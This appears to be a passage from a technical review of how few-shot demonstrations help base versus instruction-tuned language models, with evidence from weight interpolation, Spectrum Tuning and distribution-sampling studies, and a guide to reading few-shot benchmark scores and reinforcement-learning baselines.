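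The best values of λ are stronger evidence, because all except Mixtral 8x22B's lie between 0.25 and 0.75, which would be very unlikely by chance. Most datasets also have at least 1,000 questions, so random error in the average should be much smaller than the larger gains. Choosing λ on some datasets and measuring the gain on the others would give a fairer estimate.

The prompts may have disadvantaged the tuned models. The published few-shot prompts are plain text with cues like "Question:" and "Answer:", and İrsoy and colleagues mention a chat template only for AlpacaEval. Moving the weights back towards the base model could help simply because base models are better at continuing plain text. Wordy answers could also lower a tuned model's score on the datasets where it has to write out an answer.

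These explanations don't account for all the results. Wordy answers can't explain why tuning lowered Llama-2 70B's accuracy on MMLU from 69.2% to 63.6%, because İrsoy and colleagues scored MMLU only by likelihood and the model wrote no text. Tuning also raised Llama-3.2 1B's accuracy from 37.7% to 45.2%, even with the same kind of plain prompt. Testing the tuned models with their chat templates as well would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the prompts.

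Instruction following can decline much less if λ is not chosen only for the few-shot score. For Llama-2 70B, λ = 0.625 kept the win rate within 1% of the tuned model's and raised the few-shot score to about 64.5, close to the base model's 64.8. The tuned model's weaker few-shot performance was therefore not necessary for following instructions.

### Examples that carry new information

Most questions in these 21 datasets have a fixed answer that the model may already know or can find in the prompt, so examples mainly bring out an existing ability. Sorensen and colleagues focused instead on tasks that require in-context steerability. For example, if a prompt gives one person's ratings of ten films and asks for their rating of an eleventh, the model has to infer that person's taste from the examples, because general knowledge of films is not enough.

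They built Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. It includes individuals' survey answers, film ratings and judgments of sarcasm, as well as random draws and sets of interchangeable texts such as haikus. A typical prompt describes the task and then gives examples from one person or one random process. The model predicts each output from the description and the preceding examples. The reported scores are averages over different numbers of examples.

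#### Loss and accuracy

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's top answer is right. Loss also takes the model's confidence into account:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual answer)

Suppose a person chooses A in 60% of similar cases and B in 40%. One model gives A a probability of 60% and another gives it 99%. Both pick A every time, so both have an accuracy of 60%. Their average losses are

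- first model: −0.6 × ln 0.60 − 0.4 × ln 0.40 ≈ 0.67
- second model: −0.6 × ln 0.99 − 0.4 × ln 0.01 ≈ 1.85

The second model has a high loss when the person chooses B because it was nearly certain they would not. Loss can therefore rise simply because a model has become overconfident, whereas a fall in accuracy means that its top choices have become worse.

Sorensen and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma-3 12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also ran the same experiment on eight ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU.

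| Type of task and measure | Comparisons | Worse after tuning | No significant change | Better after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerability, accuracy | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Steerability, loss on fixed options | 75 | 61 | 11 | 3 |
| Steerability, loss on free text | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| Ordinary tests, accuracy | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

The counts in each accuracy row add up to one less than the stated total, but this doesn't affect the pattern. Two of the seven improvements in steerability came from predicting which chatbot replies a person would prefer, a task close to what post-training teaches.

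An unsuitable prompt probably doesn't explain the tuned models' losses. Sorensen and colleagues tried three prompts on each tuned model, one in plain text and two using its chat template, and reported results for the one that worked best. They used only the plain-text prompt on the base models. Plain text worked best for Llama, while a detailed chat prompt worked best for Gemma and Qwen. But the chat prompts for Qwen3 left its reasoning section empty, so the results don't show how well it would do if it could reason about the examples first.

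The drop in accuracy also varies a lot between tasks. On the five multiple-choice tasks that Sorensen and colleagues later held out to test their own training method, average accuracy was 42.6% for the base models and 42.7% for the tuned ones. On one of these tasks, a game about which numbers belong to a hidden set, tuning raised Llama's accuracy from 62.5% to 67.5%. Loss changed far more consistently. On the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but its loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. The clearest effect of tuning is therefore overconfidence, though tuning also makes the models' top choices worse on some tasks.

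### Sampling from a stated distribution

Overconfidence causes visible failures when a task requires varied answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they swapped the probabilities, it answered B every time. The instruction therefore affected its output, but it gave the more likely option as if it were the only right answer.

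They measured the error by total-variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the target probabilities and the observed shares. In this case it is

½ × (|1.00 − 0.70| + |0.00 − 0.30|) = 0.30

where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means that the two distributions have no outcomes in common.

Users can't raise the temperature enough to make the model answer A only 70% of the time, as instructed. Without that instruction, the model's odds in favour of A were about 665 to 1. With it, they rose to about 2.5 million to 1. Bringing them down to 7 to 3 would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's service allows at most 2.

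Demonstrations hardly helped either. Jang, Kim and Lee put 20 examples in the prompt, shuffled and in the target proportions. The average distance over five target distributions fell only from 0.52 to 0.50. When the model instead wrote a list of 20 outputs in one response, the distance was 0.03. Within a list, the model can keep track of how often it has used each answer, which it can't do across separate calls. The distance was also 0.03 when the model stated the probabilities directly, but this is an easy test because the prompt already contained the target.

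#### The same effect in base and tuned pairs

Three base models were better than their tuned versions at sampling from the targets, although they were not reliable either:

| Model | Average distance, base | Average distance, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The comparison is uneven because the base models had three examples in a plain prompt, while the tuned models had a chat prompt without examples. Jang, Kim and Lee removed this difference in a second experiment by giving every model the same prompt with three examples. They mixed the models' weights by the same formula as in partial adaptation, and also extrapolated beyond the tuned weights, to λ = 1.25.

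| λ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning only | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, full instruction tuning | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

With the prompt fixed, about three quarters of Qwen's original gap remained, so most of the gap comes from the change in weights. The error also rises almost steadily with λ, whereas İrsoy and colleagues found the best few-shot scores at intermediate values. This is probably because post-training both helps and harms performance on ordinary few-shot tasks, so a mixture can keep most of the benefit with less of the harm. When the task is to sample from a distribution, post-training seems to do only harm.

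Other results suggest that additional training alone is not the cause. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was further pretrained on a very large amount of code-focused text, had an average distance of 0.168, slightly better than its base model. In the OLMo-2 family, the distance rose at every stage of post-training, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Each stage starts from the previous one, so these figures don't show how much harm preference training or reinforcement learning would do alone.

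### Training a model to use examples

If ordinary post-training teaches models to expect one right answer, training on tasks with many possible answers might keep them more flexible. Sorensen and colleagues tested this with a method they call Spectrum Tuning, starting from the base models:

1. Write a description of a task, followed by examples of it in random order.
2. Train the model to predict each output from everything that comes before it. Only the outputs count towards the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict the description or the inputs.
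3. Leave out the description in about 20% of cases. The first output then doesn't count, since the model has no description to base it on.

For the first output, the model has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over all suitable answers. For later outputs, it can lower its loss by learning from the examples. Training made one pass over about 38,800 such sequences.

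Sorensen and colleagues then tested the models on tasks from sources not in the training data. The models trained with Spectrum Tuning had lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons. Their accuracy was significantly higher in three, lower in two and about the same in ten. Spectrum Tuning made the models' confidence more realistic, but it seldom made them better at picking the most likely answer. In one case, Llama's accuracy at predicting flight preferences fell from 42.0% to 33.4%.

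The three kinds of model used examples differently in another test, which has 22 tasks with many valid answers, such as naming a US state or a prime number. Each model answered 100 times, and the table gives the average number of different valid answers.

| Model | Description only | Three examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
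| Spectrum-tuned | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |

Given only a description, the base models produced valid answers less than 20% of the time, so three examples helped greatly by showing them what to write. The instruction-tuned models produced valid answers more than 70% of the time without examples, but they repeated the same few answers. A test that counted only valid answers would not detect this repetition. Spectrum Tuning taught the models much of what the base models had needed examples to learn, while preserving most of the variety.

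Spectrum tuning didn't otherwise replace ordinary post-training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the Spectrum-tuned Gemma scored 45.8%, about the same as the base model's 44.8% and well below the instruction-tuned model's 59.2%.

#### What part of the training matters

Sorensen and colleagues also applied Spectrum Tuning to models that were already instruction-tuned. On the multiple-choice tasks, this reduced the models' loss from 2.62 to 1.08 times the loss after standard Spectrum Tuning. Their accuracy also rose slightly, so instruction tuning had evidently not destroyed their ability to learn from examples.

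In another test, base models were trained in the same format on 3,900 sequences of ordinary questions with fixed answers. Their loss and accuracy on the steerability tasks were almost the same as after training on 3,900 sequences from Spectrum Suite. But when asked to produce varied answers from a description, they gave only 12.7 different valid answers per 100 attempts, compared with 21.8 after training on Spectrum Suite. Practice at predicting answers after a series of examples may therefore be enough to maintain much of the steerability, whereas variety depends more on seeing tasks with many valid answers.

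### Training towards one side of a disagreement

The previous experiments compare the combined effects of many training goals. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) isolated a single goal by training models to favour one side of a question about values. It steered the models by describing a point of view in the prompt and instructing them to answer accordingly, without demonstrations, so the results are only indirect evidence about few-shot examples.

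The questions come from CDEval, which presents everyday decisions with two reasonable actions. For example, someone planning a trip could fix the itinerary in advance or leave it open. The questions cover six value dimensions, such as individual choice against obligations to a group. Dierking and colleagues trained 12 copies of each model, one towards each side of each dimension. The starting models included GPT-4.1 mini, which was already post-trained, so for that model the experiment adds a further round of training.

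They then asked three things about new questions. Which side does the model choose if the prompt doesn't specify one? Does it choose the requested side when told to? And when given a description of one side, can it identify the matching action? For the last two measures, a question counted as a success only if the model got it right for both sides. A model that always chose the side it was trained on would therefore score zero. These are the averages for Llama-3.1:

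| Measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After extra recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | about 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The model almost completely lost the ability to choose the opposing side on request. On most of the questions where it didn't follow an instruction, it also failed to recognise which action matched it. Dierking and colleagues then trained it only to recognise both sides. This restored its ability to follow instructions, although it still favoured the trained side by default.

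#### Loss of recognition or a fixed habit

The recognition test may overstate how much the model had forgotten. It uses the same two actions as the training questions, so a model with a strong habit of choosing the individualist action might choose it even when asked to identify the collectivist one. A model that couldn't tell the actions apart and guessed at random would get both directions right 25% of the time. This model did so only 11% of the time, which suggests a habit of giving the trained answer.

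Results without answer options also suggest a habit. When Llama-3.1 answered in its own words, a language model rated how well its answers argued for the requested side, with 4 as neutral and 7 as full agreement. For the side that the training opposed, the rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12. This is a far smaller loss than the multiple-choice figures suggest, and the model could still usually argue for that side.

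In a replication with political survey questions, the link between recognition and following instructions was also weaker. One-sided training raised recognition from 13% to 33%, but the model followed both instructions on only 31% of questions, down from 46%. Recognition training then raised both figures to about 65%. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the original recovery doesn't prove that lost recognition was the cause, and that the similar wording of the two types of prompt may have helped.

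A model can have a strong default and still be steerable. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini at several strengths on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Even at the lowest strength, the model almost always favoured the trained side, but it still followed instructions for both sides on over 80% of questions. At the highest strength, this share fell below 25%. The strength of training may therefore matter as much as the preference it teaches.

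### Why ordinary benchmarks give conflicting results

Much of the disagreement about examples and post-training arises because some examples draw on abilities the model already has, while others supply new information. A tuned model's strong priors help on a test like MMLU, but they can interfere when the examples convey one person's preferences or an unusual rule, such as flipped labels.

Llama-3.1-8B appears in three of the studies, and whether its base or tuned version uses the prompt better depends on what the prompt is supposed to change. In İrsoy and colleagues' mostly ordinary few-shot tests, the tuned version scored 1.9 points higher than the base model. On Spectrum Suite tasks with fixed options, tuning raised the model's loss in 11 of 25 comparisons and lowered it in three. When Jang, Kim and Lee asked both versions to sample from a stated distribution, the tuned version's error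 was almost twice the base model's.

This distinction can't explain why base models scored higher in half of İrsoy and colleagues' pairs, because the tests were the same for every pair. The difference must come from the models, including how their developers trained them and how well each tuned model handled plain prompts. When post-training gives little advantage on a test, such details can determine which version scores higher.

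The amount of training could also reverse a result. Dierking and colleagues cite work by Goyal and colleagues, who found that as instruction tuning progressed, models relied first more and then less on statements in the prompt that contradicted memorised facts. A lightly tuned model could therefore use new information better than its base model, while a heavily tuned one uses it worse. Sorensen and colleagues tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the base and tuned pairs in Jang, Kim and Lee's study had 7 or 8 billion. Neither study shows whether much larger models that reason before answering lose the same flexibility.

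## How few-shot scores are reported and how to read them

Researchers who study few-shot examples usually try to keep the rest of the prompt fixed, but developers who publish benchmark tables follow no common procedure. Two scores with the same label can therefore come from quite different tests, and the number of examples is often not the most important difference between them.

### Six published tests on one benchmark

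Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, collected published scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options. Some evaluators ranked the text of each answer by its likelihood, while others compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. These are the scores for three base models:

| Published by | Examples | Scored by | Llama-2 13B | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B |
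|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 paper | 0 | Answer text | 49.4% | – | – |
| Falcon paper | 0 | Answer text | 49.4% | – | 54.9% |
| Mistral 7B paper | 0 | Probably answer text | 48.8% | – | 55.5% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 25 | Answer text | 59.4% | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3 model card | 25 | Letter | 67.6% | 78.6% | – |
| Gu and colleagues | 5 | Better of the two (here, letter) | 67.3% | 79.3% | 78.6% |

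Llama-3 8B has two "25-shot" scores that differ by 18 points. Most of that gap probably comes from scoring answer letters instead of answer texts. The scoring method also changes the model's lead over Llama-2 13B, which is 0.8 points when answer texts are scored and 11 points when letters are scored.

With letters, the scores for five and 25 examples are within a point of each other, so the extra 20 seem to add nothing. With answer texts, Llama-2 13B scored 10 points higher with 25 examples than with none, but those two tests may have differed in other ways too.

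### What OLMES standardises

Gu and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, proposed a fixed procedure called the Open Language Model Evaluation Standard, or OLMES. Its main rules for multiple-choice tests are:

1. Use the same five examples for every model. Gu and colleagues picked them by hand from each benchmark's training set and balanced the correct letters, since four As and a B might push a model towards A.
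2. Write the prompt as plain text with cues like "Question:" and "Answer:", and add no instructions except the line that MMLU has always had.
3. Test each model by letter and by answer text, and report the higher score.

For the cart question, the text version leaves out the options and compares the probability of "4 m/s²" after "Answer:" with those of the other three accelerations. The text version needs a correction for length, and OLMES prescribes one for each benchmark. On five of the ten benchmarks, the correction divides the log probability by the number of characters in the answer. The prescribed corrections came within about a point of the best one for each model.

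Gu and colleagues included both versions because models learn to answer by letter fairly late in training. For one 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, MMLU accuracy by letter stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, while accuracy by answer text was already informative. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest of 15 models were near chance by letter but above it by answer text. For strong models, the text version is the worse measure. Llama-3 70B scored 93.7% by letter and 69.0% by text. The text version also doesn't work for an option like "none of the above", which makes no sense without the other options.

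Reporting the higher score can exaggerate the difference between two models that fall on either side of this transition. On ARC-Challenge, OLMES reports 54.2% for Llama-2 7B, using answer texts, and 67.3% for Llama-2 13B, using answer letters, a gap of 13 points. The gap was 6 points on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used answer texts for both models. Both figures are correct, but the larger one includes the bigger model's skill at picking a letter. OLMES marks the scores that come from letters, so readers can check which format was used.

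OLMES always uses five examples, so its scores don't show how much the examples contribute. It also covers only base models, and Gu and colleagues left how to divide a prompt into chat messages to future work. The OLMES toolkit now also supports evaluations that don't follow the original rules. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) reports results from the toolkit with no examples, using chain of thought for MMLU and GSM8K and a chat prompt for a reading test. Readers therefore can't infer the number of examples in a prompt from the toolkit's name.

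### The same tests with and without answer options

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, includes several reading and trivia tests in two forms. In one the model writes its answer, and in the other it chooses from a list of options. These are the scores of four base models on two tests in which a passage accompanies the questions:

| Base model | CoQA, options | CoQA, written | SQuAD, options | SQuAD, written |
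|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 96.4 | 74.1 | 98.2 | 94.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.1 | 73.9 | 97.7 | 92.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 96.8 | 40.4 | 97.9 | 64.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.8 | 12.4 | 97.7 | 92.4 |

When the four models choose from given options, their scores are within two points of each other on both tests. When they write their own answers, their CoQA scores range from 12 to 74. Gemma 3 can evidently read a passage and write a short answer, because it scores 92.4 on SQuAD. Its 12.4 on CoQA is probably due to the form of its answers. For example, it may keep writing after the answer or reply in full sentences where the answer key has two words. Counting such responses would show whether this is the cause. Someone who saw only the CoQA scores for written answers might conclude that Gemma 3 is very bad at reading comprehension.

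For small models that score at chance on most tests, the Olmo team doesn't use accuracy at all. It measures how many bits the model needs to encode the correct answer, per byte of text:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(answer | prompt) / number of bytes in the answer

"4 m/s²" takes up seven bytes, because the superscript needs two. If a model gives it a probability of 1/128, the score is 7/7 = 1 bit per byte. If the probability rises to 1/16, the score falls to 4/7, or about 0.57, even if a wrong answer is still more likely. Bits per byte therefore shows progress before accuracy improves. It also depends on format, because a demonstration that shows how to write the units would make the same answer more probable without changing the model's knowledge of force.

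### How examples enter a chat template

With tuned models, the evaluator also chooses where to put the demonstrations. By default, lm-evaluation-harness makes them separate turns, but its *Chat Templates* guide describes a setting that puts them all in a single user message. The evaluator can also add a system instruction or begin the model's reply with words such as "The answer is: ". With two options for each of these three settings, "5-shot with chat template" can refer to eight different prompts.

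If the examples are turns, the conversation already contains three single-letter replies from the model, and another letter is the obvious continuation. If they are all in one user message, the model may answer in its usual style, with an explanation first. Presenting the examples as turns should therefore produce more readable answers, but it also discourages the model from working out the acceleration before it answers, which could make more of those answers wrong. Starting the reply with "The answer is: " carries the same risk even without examples.

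Spacing also affects likelihood scoring, because most models treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as two different tokens. In plain text, the harness puts a space between "Answer:" and the letter. With a chat template, it omits the space because the marker for the model's turn already separates the two. If the evaluator scored the letter with a space when the model would write it without one, the score would reflect the probability of the wrong token. In plain prompts, OLMES puts a space before each option's letter so that it matches the letter after "Answer:". Putting an OLMES prompt into a chat template without adjusting the spaces could reintroduce the mismatch.

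No prompt format is neutral for comparing a base model with its tuned version, because plain text favours the base model and the chat template favours the tuned one. Running the tuned model in both formats, as Sorensen and colleagues did, at least shows how much the format affects its score.

### One base model with scores from 0% to 75%

The prompt matters even more when researchers report that reinforcement learning has improved a base model, because the reported gain is the final score minus the starting score. Many such studies start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Three papers give its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues compared prompt templates. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained the model with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large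 Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports results from training on a single algebra problem and from using that problem as a demonstration in the prompt.

| Prompt | Examples | Accuracy | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation template from DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0 | 0.0% | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen's default prompt | 0 | 49.4% | Shao and colleagues |
| Qwen's default prompt | 0 | 50.6% | Liu and colleagues |
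| One of Qwen's official examples | 1 | 54.0% | One-example study |
| Qwen's four official examples | 4 | 59.2% | One-example study |
| Four examples | 4 | 61.6% | Liu and colleagues |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text, then the question | 0 | 68.8% | Shao and colleagues |
| The question alone | 0 | 69.0% | Liu and colleagues |
| The algebra problem used for training | 1 | 75.4% | One-example study |

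Where two groups used similar prompts, their results agree to within about two points, so chance can't account for most of the variation. The number of examples doesn't predict the score well. Two prompts with no examples scored higher than the prompt with four, and the two prompts with one example scored 21 points apart.

Liu and colleagues also showed how this affects a reported gain. They used reinforcement learning to train the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with three different templates. With suitable training questions, all three runs reached an average accuracy of about 40% across five tests.

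| Template | Average before training | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation template from DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 7.9% | 32 points |
| Qwen's template | 24.2% | 16 points |
| None | 33.1% | 7 points |

A paper could truthfully report any of these gains for the same model. Liu and colleagues conclude that an unsuitable template destroys much of the model's ability to answer, and that training then rebuilds it. The choice of training questions mattered most when the template was unsuitable. With Qwen's own template, training on easy school arithmetic nearly doubled accuracy on the harder tests, which suggests that the training reinforced reasoning the model could already do.

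### An audit of understated baselines

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu audited seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including the two on spurious rewards and on a single training example. They compared each paper's score for the model before training with the scores in Qwen's own reports or in a standardised evaluation called Sober Reasoning. Most of the papers reported a starting score that was much too low, and in several cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in the Qwen or Sober Reasoning evaluation. They list likely causes such as unsuitable prompts, weak answer extraction, poorly chosen temperatures and short response limits. They argue that few-shot examples can improve a base model's formatting without training, so any training method that claims to improve reasoning should at least beat them.

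*Spurious Rewards* reports a starting score of 49.4%, but the auditors put the correct score at 64.3%. Graphcore Research's review of the paper, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, therefore subtracted about 15 points from each gain. This left gains of roughly 15 points for training on correct answers, 10 for rewarding wrong answers, 5 for random rewards and none for rewarding only the format.

The subtraction is valid only if the better evaluation would not raise the trained model's score. A reader raised this objection on LessWrong, under the auditors' summary, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. A better procedure might add the same 15 points before and after training, which would leave the gain unchanged. The auditors agreed that someone should ideally test all the models the same way, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models were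 not available. They narrowed their point to whether training improves reasoning if different settings can also raise accuracy. The reader concluded that the papers provided too little evidence for their claims, which is a fair summary and weaker than saying the claims are false.

Shao and colleagues' expanded paper answers much of this objection. They tested five prompts before training, including the one from Sober Reasoning, and got starting scores from 49.4% to 68.8%. They then trained the model with each prompt. Three of the prompts, with starting scores of 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2%, led to similar accuracy after training, so the gain depended on the starting score, much as in Liu and colleagues' experiment. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, acknowledges that different prompts make baselines hard to compare but maintains that the team's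 results hold across prompts.

In *Spurious Rewards*, training with random rewards raised accuracy by 21.4 points, from 49.4% to 70.8%. Putting placeholder Latin in front of the question raised it by 19.4 points without any training, so most of this headline gain was available from a change of prompt. Training on correct answers reached 78.5%, about 10 points above the best of the five prompts, so correct rewards seem to have added something more. The paper's version for the 2026 ICML conference still reports the 21.4-point gain and attributes it to a bias in the training algorithm that amplifies behaviors learned in pretraining.

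Memorisation is another possible explanation. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their opening text, whereas Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes a test. If random rewards work because Qwen is good at mathematics, they should also work on new problems that can't have been in its training data. The review reports that only correct rewards gave stable gains on such problems, but it also cites gains from random rewards in other model families and treats the question as open. A few-shot prompt can also raise a score by cueing a remembered solution, especially on a benchmark older than the model.

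### When better formatting brings more correct answers

It would be easy to assume that low baselines come mostly from correct answers that the scorer can't read. For this model, that seems to be a small part of the problem. Shao and colleagues published the share of readable responses for each prompt, and dividing accuracy by that share gives the accuracy among readable responses:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Readable responses | Correct among readable |
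|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% | 63% |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8% | 72.1% | 77% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2% | 85.4% | 74% |
| Sober Reasoning | 61.6% | 93.1% | 66% |
| Placeholder Latin | 68.8% | 84.1% | 82% |

The "Math Problem:" prompt produced the fewest readable responses but still scored 6 points higher than the default. If the placeholder had only made more responses readable, and 63% of those had still been correct, accuracy would have risen to about 53% instead of the observed 69%.

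The one-example study provides more direct evidence from the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The researchers trained it with a reward for any answer that a program could extract, right or wrong. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 65.0%, compared with 73.6% when they rewarded only correct answers on the same training problems. Rewarding format alone therefore produced more than three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers.

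However, only 60% of the model's responses contained a boxed answer before training, so the researchers checked whether the ordinary scorer had missed correct answers in the rest. They had another language model, QwQ-32B, read the responses and accept a correct answer anywhere in the text. This gave an accuracy of 35.8%, almost exactly the ordinary scorer's result. In terms of S = K × F, F was already close to 1, so the format reward must have raised K. One response from the untrained model repeats the word "Highlight" and never reaches an answer. A model that learns to finish with a boxed answer has to stop repeating itself like this, and it then solves problems that it could have solved before.

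This differs from Lyu's finding that base models stated many correct answers outside the answer box on multiple-choice tests. "Format" can therefore mean two things in these debates, and the only way to tell which one applies is to read the unparsed responses.

### Unfinished answers

An evaluator also has to decide how long a model may write. A response that reaches the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong, so the limit can favour whichever model is briefer. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, measured this for 20 models that developers had trained by reinforcement learning from existing reasoning models. Yang's starting point is the product

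accuracy = share of responses that finish × share of finished responses that are correct

At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, differences in how often the models finished accounted for 82% of the change in accuracy on physics and mathematics problems (95% interval 77% to 86%). Yang then selected problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens, using half the samples to choose the problems and the other half to score them. At that limit, the trained models got 68% right and the starting models got 44%. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the starting models got 80%. The higher limit closed the entire gap on these problems and most of the gap on those chosen at 8,000 tokens.

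Training also improved accuracy where the length limit was not a problem. Sixteen of the models were trained from a starting model that already finished at least 93% of its physics responses at the length used in training. In all 16, finished responses became more accurate, by about 3 points on average. This gain is much smaller than some comparisons at short limits suggest.

Training can also make responses longer. The base model Qwen2.5-7B finished 98% of its responses within 2,000 tokens, but Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, which was trained from it, finished only 65%. A short token limit chosen to suit the base model would make this training look worse than it was. Demonstrations could have a similar effect, since a model that copies short worked solutions is more likely to finish within the limit than one that copies long ones.

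### Reading a two-by-two table

The most informative basic report tests both versions of a model with and without examples. Dogan and colleagues did this for Qwen2-VL-7B, the model that reads images:

| | No examples | Four examples | Gain from examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 36.2% | 79.1% | +42.9 |
| Instruction-tuned | 76.0% | 80.2% | +4.2 |
| Tuned minus base | +39.8 | +1.1 | −38.7 |

The 39.8-point difference without examples is the most likely to mislead because it combines any improvement in ability with the tuned model's advantage in recognizing the task and the answer format. Lenient answer extraction or soft-prompt tuning could reduce the part that comes from format.

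Comparing the base model with examples (79.1%) to the tuned model without them (76.0%) tests each in its usual setting. This helps answer practical questions, such as whether training was worthwhile when a few examples could be supplied with little effort. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu recommend this comparison as a minimum, though they concede that it isn't entirely fair to the tuned model. It also can't show that the two models have the same knowledge, because the examples may help the base model, while training has changed the tuned model in several ways.

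When both prompts include examples, the tuned model leads by only 1.1 points. Of these comparisons, this one comes closest to comparing ability, because both models have seen the task and the format. It can still understate the tuned model's ability if short examples stop the model from reasoning or if the prompt is plain text.

The base model gained 38.7 points more from the examples than the tuned model did, which measures how much more it depended on them. The tuned model's smaller room for improvement can't explain a difference this large. A smaller difference would need more caution because random error in all four scores affects it. On a 500-question test with scores like these, the standard error of the difference would be nearly 4 points if the errors were independent, about twice that of a single score.

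Many papers, including the one-example study, don't report how the trained model scores when it is also given examples. In that study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 51.0% on MATH-500 with neither examples nor training, 75.4% with the algebra problem as a demonstration, and 79.2% after training on that problem. The demonstration alone raised the score 87% as much as training did, and the remaining gap of 3.8 points is less than twice its standard error. If the trained model also scored about 79% with the demonstration, the example and the training probably supplied the same thing, whereas a score of 90% would mean they supplied different things. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the demonstration raised the score only 63% as much as training did, so the two were not interchangeable.

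### What to report with a score

A reader can interpret a few-shot score much better if the developer publishes these details for each model and each prompt:

- the number of demonstrations, including zero, and whether every model had the same number
- the source of the demonstrations and their full text, because two single examples can give results 21 points apart
- the exact prompt, with any chat template and system instruction, and whether the demonstrations are separate turns or part of one message
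- the scoring method, meaning either the extraction program and its version or, for likelihood scoring, whether it compares letters or answer texts and how it corrects for length
- the stopping rule, with the token limit, any stop words and the share of responses that reached the limit
- the share of responses from which the scorer could extract no answer, and how many of those a person or another model judged to be correct

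Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also ask researchers to release the trained models and the individual responses behind each score. With the responses, anyone can apply a different extractor or count the unfinished answers without running the model again. Testing a different prompt or a longer output limit still requires the model.
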